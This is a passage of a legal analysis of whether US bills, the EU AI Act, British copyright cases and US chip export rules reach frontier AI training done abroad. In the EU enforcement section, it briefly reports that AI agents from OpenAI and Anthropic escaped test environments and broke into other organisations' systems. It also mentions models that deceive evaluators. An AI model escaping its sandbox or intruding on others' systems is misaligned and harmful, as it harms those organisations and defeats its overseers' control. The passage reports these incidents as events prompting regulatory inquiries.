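By preempting state law, the bill could also let developers avoid some duties by training abroad, which they mostly cannot do now. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the preemption clause targets. If Congress displaced those laws and courts then limited parts of the federal act to domestic training, a developer training abroad could have fewer duties than it has now. The revision Trahan outlined in November would avoid this by keeping state laws that are more protective.

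The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their models and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would cover a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The system must have used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud market prices, so a developer could not get under the threshold by training where electricity is cheap. The customers don't have to be American, but the bill would not cover a company that uses a model only internally.

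Unlike the FRONTIER Act's definitions, the kill switch bill refers to conduct abroad. It lets the Department of Homeland Security investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". A court could read this as a sign that Congress expected the bill's duties to apply abroad, but a power to investigate doesn't itself impose a duty on developers.

The strictest proposal has the least certain reach abroad. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in September 2026, announced a bill that would ban AI systems matching or exceeding human abilities across a broad range of tasks and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy such systems, and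 violators could face 20 years in prison. If the bill used only those general words, courts would probably confine the ban to the United States. The ban would then give developers a strong reason to train abroad without prohibiting them from doing so. The summary proposes international agreements, work with allies and export controls to address development elsewhere. It also mentions penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the ban, which prosecutors could try to use against a company that moved its training.

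| Bill | What brings a company under it | A San Francisco company's run in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Activity in interstate or foreign commerce, and training above 10^26 operations | Reporting duties probably apply; rules on the training itself are uncertain |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A costly system offered to others, with $500 million in yearly revenue from it | Duties probably apply once the company sells the model; none for a model it only uses internally |
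| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (sponsors' summary) | Development or deployment by any "person or entity" | Uncertain without words that extend the ban abroad |

No bill in the table depends on US nationality or on sales to American customers. Two other bills come closer to regulating infrastructure. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would require proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) concerns data centres, as its title indicates, and a moratorium on building them at home would by itself increase the incentive to build abroad.

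### How wording opens or closes the foreign route

The wording of the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer could determine whether companies can avoid the act by training abroad. If Congress limited the definition to entities that train a model "in the United States", the San Francisco company could avoid it by renting chips in Abu Dhabi, unless a court counted its engineers' remote work as training in the United States.

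If the definition instead covered training "inside or outside the United States", a court would have the clear indication it needs to apply the act abroad. Even rules on how the company trains would then bind it in Abu Dhabi. Its Emirati subsidiary could still argue that it doesn't operate in US commerce. Congress could address this as it did in 1991, by presuming that a parent has done whatever a company it controls does. To escape the act, a developer would then have to move its seat and stop serving the American market.

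The bill's definition of an affiliate covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting slip, and a court might interpret the definition to include direct subsidiaries. If it did not, the Emirati subsidiary's spending would not count towards the parent's total, which decides whether the stricter duties apply. The kill switch bill avoids the problem by covering any entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another.

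### Regulating the developer or the cloud provider

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate developers according to their annual spending on AI research or computing, rather than set a threshold for each model. Their argument also applies to foreign sites, though it isn't about them. They point out that under such a threshold, officials would have to decide whether a model's training total includes failed runs, restarts and the computing used to create artificial training data. A developer that trains in two countries could exploit each of these uncertainties. Annual spending is easier to total, and the law could count money spent in Abu Dhabi the same way as money spent in California.

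A compute threshold for each model can also miss important work. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although its training probably used well under 10^26 operations. Its strength came largely from later training and from extra computing while it answered. A developer could do such work in a modest data centre abroad without triggering a duty based on training compute, but a duty based on the developer's total spending would still apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US firms build frontier systems, so regulators would have few companies to follow.

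Spending thresholds also have gaps. A small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, for example by modifying a powerful one whose weights are public. A developer could put a foreign project into a joint venture that it doesn't legally control, so that the spending counts as someone else's. And a law that covered only American companies would let their foreign competitors sell in the United States without the same duties. The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these gaps by combining a compute threshold with spending tiers.

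Congress could also put duties on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. A provider knows who its customers are, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can cut them off. An American provider must obey US law even when its data centre is in Abu Dhabi, so Congress could require it to report large training runs there without sending inspectors.

The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, under emergency economic powers and Executive Orders 13984 and 14110. American providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The rule also covered only foreign customers, so it was a poor fit for American developers that train abroad. If the San Francisco company had rented the chips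 in its own name, the provider would have had nothing to report, though it might have had to report the company's Emirati subsidiary.

Providers can't easily tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and they know little about how dangerous the model is. Some also compete with their customers, so a duty to monitor customers could expose a rival's research. Google and xAI train in their own data centres, so a report from the provider would add no independent check. The hardest case is a data centre that an Emirati company owns and operates, because a duty on American providers wouldn't cover it. The US government would have to reach that operator through the American chips in the building.

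## European Union and British law on models trained elsewhere

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. If the San Francisco company trains in Abu Dhabi and sells the result in Germany, it has the same duties as a company that trains in Paris. Copyright law in the EU and Britain instead depends on where copying takes place, and developers copy huge numbers of texts and images to train a model. The AI Act's drafters tried to stop companies from avoiding European copyright standards by training abroad, but lawyers disagree about whether they succeeded.

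### What brings a foreign model under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers from outside the EU. Article 3 defines placing on the market as supplying a model there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. The European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list ways of doing this, such as through a programming interface, a download or a chatbot app. A provider that offers its model through a free app in France is therefore covered.

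Under EU law, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The San Francisco parent might argue under SB 53 that only its Emirati subsidiary trained the model. That defence would not help in Europe, because a parent that orders a model from its subsidiary and releases it under its own name is the provider.

Frontier models fall into a stricter category called general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to belong to this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. The count covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, as in California, and also the computing used to create synthetic training data.

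### The duties and when they begin

Article 53 requires every provider to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The act's list of what the documentation must contain includes the training process, the computing power and the energy used, but not the location of the data centre.

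Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Abu Dhabi data centre would be part of that infrastructure while it held the weights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days. They must do so even if the theft has hurt no one, which California's law does not require.

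Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office. Officials therefore have a contact within their own jurisdiction, but the representative has no independent right to enter a foreign data centre.

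Some of these duties begin before a model is finished. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run.

| Stage | What a developer planning a European release must do |
|---|---|
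| Before the main training run | Estimate the computing power and notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will exceed 10^25 operations |
| During training | Assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model, although the extent of these duties before release is in dispute |
| Before release | Complete the tests, appoint a representative, and have the documentation, copyright policy and data summary ready |
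| After release | Report serious incidents and keep the risk assessment and documentation current |

The training stage is disputed because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. On a broad reading of the exclusion, the EU has no authority over a company's work in Abu Dhabi until the company releases the model in Europe. On a narrower reading, a company that releases a model in Europe is also responsible for how it managed the risks during training. Neither reading gives the Commission authority over a model that never reaches Europe.

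Models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Three ways to stay outside the act

If the company never releases the model and lets only its own engineers use it, it has not placed the model on the EU market. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) likewise describes models used only for internal processes as largely exempt. But the act's preamble limits the exemption to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used the unreleased model to run a service for European customers could lose the exemption. One that used it in the Gulf to design its next model would probably keep the exemption and have no duties under the act for what may be its most capable model.

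The company could instead sell the model everywhere except Europe, as some companies have done with particular products. The act applies model by model, so the company could keep selling an older model in Europe while withholding a newer one. It would lose the newer model's European revenue but would not have to move anything. The withheld model could still harm Europeans, for example if someone elsewhere used it to attack a European hospital's computers.

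In the third case, another firm, such as a Brazilian software company, builds the San Francisco company's model into a customer-service product and sells it in Spain. The guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market, and the San Francisco company remains its provider even though it never dealt with a European customer. The San Francisco company can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU. If the Brazilian company sells there anyway, it becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document a training process it did not run, which gives it a strong reason to choose another model.

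Firms that build on a model can also help enforce the act. They may complain to the European Commission if they believe the model's provider has broken its duties, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These firms may notice missing documentation, but they are unlikely to know much about security where the provider trained the model.

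### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

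The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, but it does not need foreign courts to keep a model off the European market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the AI Office can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The office can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding, which would let it negotiate terms for a foreign training site.

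Under an implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, officials can test models through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but none of these powers lets them enter a data centre. Most frontier training already happens outside the EU, so a developer's move from Texas to Abu Dhabi would hardly change the Commission's access. The Commission would still depend on the company's documents and answers.

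The Commission first used its powers three weeks after it received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on August 26. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about physical and digital security, outside testers' access, and monitoring after release. The other asked companies about their training data and compliance with EU copyright law. Euractiv reported more than 30 recipients for this second set. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later spoke of about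 20 and confirmed that the Commission had questioned Chinese firms.

Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one receives a second request before it risks a fine for not responding. A company that gives false answers also risks a fine.

The first dispute over the act's reach concerns testing rather than training. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

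Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exclusion for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and that they expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it had fined neither company by early December. If it adopted this view of internal research and won in court, it could also examine how a developer managed risks during a training run abroad, at least for models sold in Europe. The exclusion would not cover tests of a model already on the European market.

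The incidents also show how much the Commission relies on the companies for information. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said developers did not always know what their own agents were doing. An open letter described by Uuk calls for the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing use and test results. That capacity would help wherever training takes place.

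### Copyright and Recital 106

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the owners have not opted out. Owners of online works can opt out through machine-readable signals. Some other countries give owners less control, so a developer could try to benefit by copying and training there.

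The copyright policy that Article 53 requires must respect these opt-outs, but the article does not mention copying abroad. Under *Recital 106*, in the act's preamble, the duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. The stated purpose is to stop any provider from gaining an advantage in Europe by using lower copyright standards than the EU's. The drafters thus tried to make the rule depend on where a model is offered rather than where the copying happens.

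Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, illustrates the conflict with an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert. A company collects its data and trains its model in Japan, which has looser rules on data mining. It then offers the model in Europe, and a European rights holder sues because the company ignored an opt-out. A European court might not have jurisdiction. Even if it did, it would apply Japanese copyright law to copying in Japan, so the company would probably win.

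He argues that the recital exceeds its legal role, because recitals explain a law's articles but cannot create duties. Article 53 requires a policy on EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Japan, so on his reading the recital adds a rule that the article does not contain. He also argues that a preamble should not alter a separate body of law, and that it is unreasonable to punish a company that obeyed the copyright law that applied to it. Meta and Google, which would benefit from his reading, supported the project through the paper's publisher, the Lisbon Council, though he states that he worked independently.

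Other scholars rely on Article 2, which is binding. Giuseppe Abbamonte regards the copyright policy as a condition of entry to the European market. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further and argue that, through this condition, EU copyright directives bind companies outside the EU. Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can justifiably govern the copying because it is an essential step in making a model that people use in Europe. Quintais replies that copying data and supplying a finished model are separate acts under both copyright law and the AI Act.

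The market-entry argument is stronger than Rosati's because it doesn't require EU copyright law to apply in Japan. The EU already sets import conditions based on conduct abroad. In *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (2016), the Court of Justice held that companies could not rely on animal tests done elsewhere to prove that cosmetics were safe for the European market. But that ban was in the regulation's articles, while the AI Act's clearest statement on foreign copying is in its preamble. The market-entry reading is plausible, but a company facing a fine for its training abroad would have a serious argument in court.

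The two sides disagree less about the remedy than about the duty. Quintais accepts that a provider could breach the AI Act without infringing copyright. The Commission could fine the provider, but the act gives rights holders no right to sue. A rights holder whose work a company copied in Japan could complain to the AI Office, but it might not act.

Developers may also find it hard to keep all their copying outside the EU. In an earlier Wolters Kluwer post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, Quintais accepts that EU law should apply if a developer collects web data with a clear connection to EU territory. In his later paper, he doubts that courts could reliably locate the copying, because networks store copies of the same page on servers around the world. A developer can also buy a dataset from a company that has no duties under the AI Act, and may then be unable to tell which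 copyright owners had opted out when that company collected the data.

The code of practice partly avoids the dispute. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to apply a copyright policy to every model they place on the EU market and to follow opt-out signals when they collect data from the web. A company that keeps this promise in Abu Dhabi gains no copyright advantage by training there. Companies that refuse to sign must show in some other way that they comply.

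### Getty Images v Stability AI

Britain has not passed a safety law for frontier developers, and its most important court decision so far on training abroad is about copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in 2023, claiming that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. British copyright law covers only copying in the United Kingdom, so the claim depended on where the training took place.

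Stability said that the training had taken place abroad. In December 2023 the High Court refused to dismiss the claim before trial because the evidence on location was incomplete. At the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and withdrew the claim. The court therefore never decided whether training a model on copyrighted photographs without permission infringes British copyright. Stability was based in London and only the computers were abroad, but that was not enough to bring the copying under British law. The outcome does not show that Stability chose those computers to avoid copyright law.

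Getty also argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering the finished model there. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. This rule could have made the place of training irrelevant. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as model weights. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over early versions that had generated its watermarks. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal her ruling on infringing copies.

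A week after the British judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result on similar technology. In a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights, it held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the memorised lyrics were copies. The decision was open to appeal. If higher courts adopted that view, a developer could infringe copyright by storing weights that contain memorised works on European servers, even if it had trained the model in Japan or Abu Dhabi. Training abroad would then protect only developers whose models had not memorised protected works, or who also kept the weights outside Europe.

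In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice received its first case on the subject, *Like Company v Google Ireland*, in which a Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot counts as copying and whether the exception for text and data mining covers it. The case was still pending in June 2025, when Quintais published his paper. The questions concern whether training is lawful, not which country's law applies, so the answers may not resolve the conflict over Recital 106.

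## Export licences as a means of US oversight abroad

Advanced American chips stay under US export law after they reach a foreign data centre. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover the first shipment, later sales and, since November 2026, some changes in who uses the computing power. This gives the US government leverage over an Emirati data centre operator. BIS has used this leverage mainly to keep computing power from China. None of the rules it published for advanced chips between 2024 and 2026 required a developer to test a model for safety, report an AI accident or give officials access to a model.

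### How the EAR follow a chip

Suppose the San Francisco company wants 100,000 Nvidia chips for its site in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia designs the chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes them, and they may never enter the United States. The EAR still cover them through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain American technology. A chip covered this way stays covered inside a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

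The exporter must first classify the chip. The most powerful data centre chips fall into category 3A090.a, weaker ones into 3A090.b, and servers containing them into 4A090. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations times the number of bits in each operation. A chip falls into the top category at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

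Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on which group BIS has put the destination country in. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, while D:1 and D:4 contain others that raise concerns about security or missile technology. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a country in any of these groups, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6, which contain closer partners. The company could therefore send its chips to France without a licence, but it needed one for the Emirates until July 2026 because the country was in D:4.

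A sale can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or how the chips will be used. Mondaq reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sales to any buyer need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, even if the chips go to Singapore or the Emirates. The EAR restrict sales for certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

When an export needs a licence, BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a limit on the number of chips, a list of permitted customers or regular reports. The exporter must pass the conditions on to the recipient. If the Emirati operator later sells the servers to a company in Oman, the sale is a re-export. If it sells them to another Emirati company, the sale is an "in-country transfer". Either sale may need its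 own authorisation.

Penalties for export violations are much higher than those in the state safety laws. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the Abu Dhabi order is worth $3 billion, so the maximum would be $6 billion. Wilful violations can also bring 20 years in prison. BIS can revoke licences or bar a company from dealing in US goods, which would probably hurt a frontier developer more than a fine.

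### What BIS asked for in return for chips

In September 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which allowed approved foreign data centres to receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to disclose their customers and their physical and network security measures, keep records, report to BIS and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

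Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, the Emirates' main AI company, had come with a similar bargain a few months earlier. The two companies signed an assurance agreement after consulting both governments, and Microsoft presented it as a binding commitment to develop AI responsibly as well as securely. It may be the closest the Gulf deals have come to imposing a safety duty, but the companies made the commitment to each other and did not publish the full text.

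The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. It extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. The rule offered easier access to anyone who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. These were mostly security measures, such as protecting chips and weights from theft and checking customers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security standards from January 2026.

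The rule also limited how much computing power American companies could place abroad. A US company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put at most a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and at most 7 percent in any one country there. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in the Emirates, fewer than the 100,000 it would need to match the Grok 4 run in about a hundred days. The caps would have kept the largest training runs in the United States or its close allies, whatever the developer's reason for going abroad.

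A second control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also applied to weights produced abroad with controlled American chips, so the EAR would still have covered the San Francisco company's model in Abu Dhabi. An exception would have let companies from the United States and close allies move weights to many countries if they met security conditions.

The government never enforced any of this. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed the 2024 data centre authorisation along with the caps and the control on weights.

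Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) also describes a policy on AI training that BIS issued on the day of that announcement. Exporters may need a licence if they know that the chips will be used to train a model for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy also covers Americans who provide services for such training. BIS therefore already claims some authority over model training, but it considers who will use the model and for what, not whether the developer trained it safely.

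In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Later that year Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The Commerce Department said that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Its public description mentions no safety clause, but it did not publish the licences, so one of them could contain such a clause.

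The most detailed published conditions of the period concern China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The rule caps export volume and requires buyers to have adequate security procedures and to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must also test the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the rule allows, but the test does not cover the models that Chinese companies will train on them.

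### Licence-free chips for the Emirates

In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates from country groups D:3 and D:4 into A:5, the group for close partners. That would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, kept the requirement but exempted a list of approved recipients. The list contains Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

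OpenAI, which is on the list of exempt companies, can now send 100,000 chips to its own site in Abu Dhabi without asking BIS. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need a licence or have to apply to join. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule sets no safety criterion for approval and does not require companies to test models, report incidents or admit evaluators.

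It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers rented computing power, because the recipient and "all end users" must be approved. If Anthropic rented computing power in Abu Dhabi from Amazon, Amazon would be the recipient, but BIS might regard Anthropic as an end user. BIS has traditionally taken an end user to be someone who receives the goods, which a remote customer does not. But it has begun to treat some remote customers as users of the chips, so a cautious supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

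The rule ended a procedure that regularly gave officials a chance to set terms. The Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that American companies had previously needed licences, which could take months and often ran late. BIS expected only about 50 fewer applications a year across all goods, but a single application can cover enough chips for a frontier training run.

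The exemption is less secure for G42 and Core42 than for the American companies, because theirs expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's preamble, if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could meet the requirement. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or the government might require majority American ownership. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to a US company.

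If G42 became an American company, Congress could impose duties on it directly, including at its Emirati sites, as it could on the San Francisco company. If G42 only registered a holding company in Delaware and kept its Emirati owners and managers, the US government could sue the holding company but would still depend on people in Abu Dhabi to comply.

### The remote access rule and the Qatar approval

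A rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026, after the Commerce Department concluded that Chinese companies barred from buying such chips were renting them in Southeast Asian data centres. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Its main provision requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

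That is a low threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed it, while the 100,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example have about 130 times as much computing power. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, because the rule counts them together. American operators are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

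The rule also applies after the chips arrive. If the Abu Dhabi operator begins renting enough capacity to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even though no server has moved. Operators that provided such access before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS relies on suppliers to find out who the customers are. A company selling chips to a foreign data centre must collect information on how the operator checks its customers and whether people or companies in D:5 countries own or control them. If the operator refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that suppliers must look for customers who train models on behalf of companies in D:5 countries.

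The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, so the San Francisco company could build in Malaysia without a licence. Its supplier would have to send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type, number and computing power of the chips. BIS could use these reports to spot a cluster large enough for frontier training, but the supplier doesn't have to state what the chips are for.

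Four days after the rule took effect, Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, nearly nine times the limit it had set for either the Emirates or Saudi Arabia in 2025. WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies and the rest to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. The reported terms don't mention the models that QAI or the American companies will train. But Qatar still needed approval, so the Commerce Department had a chance to set safety terms, a chance it had given up for OpenAI in the Emirates.

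### Duties that survive without a licence

A company that needs no licence must still obey the rest of the EAR. The UAE rule leaves the restrictions on prohibited users and uses in place, and exporters must still screen the parties, check for sanctions and keep records, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes. They must keep the records for five years. The table compares the duties of an approved developer such as OpenAI at three sites, and covers only those under the EAR.

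| | Own site in Abu Dhabi | Own site in Malaysia | Own site in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the chips | Not needed | Not needed if the supplier reports each month | Not needed, because nobody exports the chips |
| Renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Outside the remote access rule |
| Information from the site on its customer checks | The supplier must obtain it | The supplier must obtain it | Outside the remote access rule |
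| Safety tests, AI incident reports or access to models | None | None | None |

Moving abroad increases a developer's duties to check its customers. A company can rent chips in a Texas data centre to a Chinese customer without triggering the remote access rule, but it cannot do so on any scale from a site in Malaysia without a licence. On safety, the EAR treat sites in Texas, Malaysia and Abu Dhabi alike. If an intruder copied a model's weights in Abu Dhabi, the company would have no duty under the chip rules to tell BIS. BIS asks companies to disclose their own breaches of export law, but a theft they tried to prevent, or a dangerous result in a test, is not necessarily a breach.

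Before November, BIS had a dormant control on model weights. Now a developer can copy an ordinary commercial model's weights to most countries without a licence, unless it knows of a prohibited user or use. The government can still act against a particular model, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed, but only if it knows of a problem.

### Whether BIS could make safety a licence condition

BIS could now, for example, refuse to license chips for a training site abroad unless the developer notifies it of every training run above 10^26 operations, reports thefts of model weights, and lets CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine the model before anyone uses it. Whether this condition would be lawful depends first on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls that protect national security or significantly advance US foreign policy. A model that could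 help design a biological weapon or break into power grids is clearly a national security concern, and these are the risks that testers look for in frontier models.

Precedent supports a broad reading of the act. BIS restricts police equipment and some surveillance technology because of human rights abuses, a purpose that has little to do with military power. Its May 2025 policy treats some AI training as subject to export controls, and its China rule already makes independent testing a condition of sale. The remote access rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content to users, so it already distinguishes between AI systems by function. A condition based on what a model can do would extend these practices.

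The objection is that the act controls exports, while a safety test concerns what an American company does with its own chips. BIS can plausibly ask whether the chips will reach an adversary. It has a weaker basis for asking whether the company's model deceives its evaluators, since the company would not face that question if it trained the model in the United States. Moving the chips abroad does not make the model more deceptive, so BIS would have to explain why the export creates the danger. The explanation is simple for model weights, which may be easier to steal from a foreign site and could then reach a hostile government.

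BIS's record also weakens its case. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale points out that BIS later supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. Congress did not pass it, and BIS issued the rule anyway. A company challenging a safety condition could argue that BIS knew its powers covered only the hardware. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

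But a company would have trouble getting a court to hear that argument. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal rules, so BIS did not have to invite comments before it issued the UAE rule. A company could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted entirely beyond its powers, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court limited claims that an agency exceeded its powers to extreme cases. The company would also be suing the agency that decides whether to license its next shipment. Most developers would probably accept a tolerable condition rather than wait for a judgment.

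A licence condition covering the security of weights, thefts and the location of large training runs therefore looks defensible. A condition covering every kind of safety test is more open to challenge, though BIS might never have to defend it. Congress could settle the matter by adding AI safety to the purposes of the export control act. It could also pass the FRONTIER Act and let BIS require compliance with it at foreign sites, which would avoid much of the uncertainty over whether the FRONTIER Act applies abroad.

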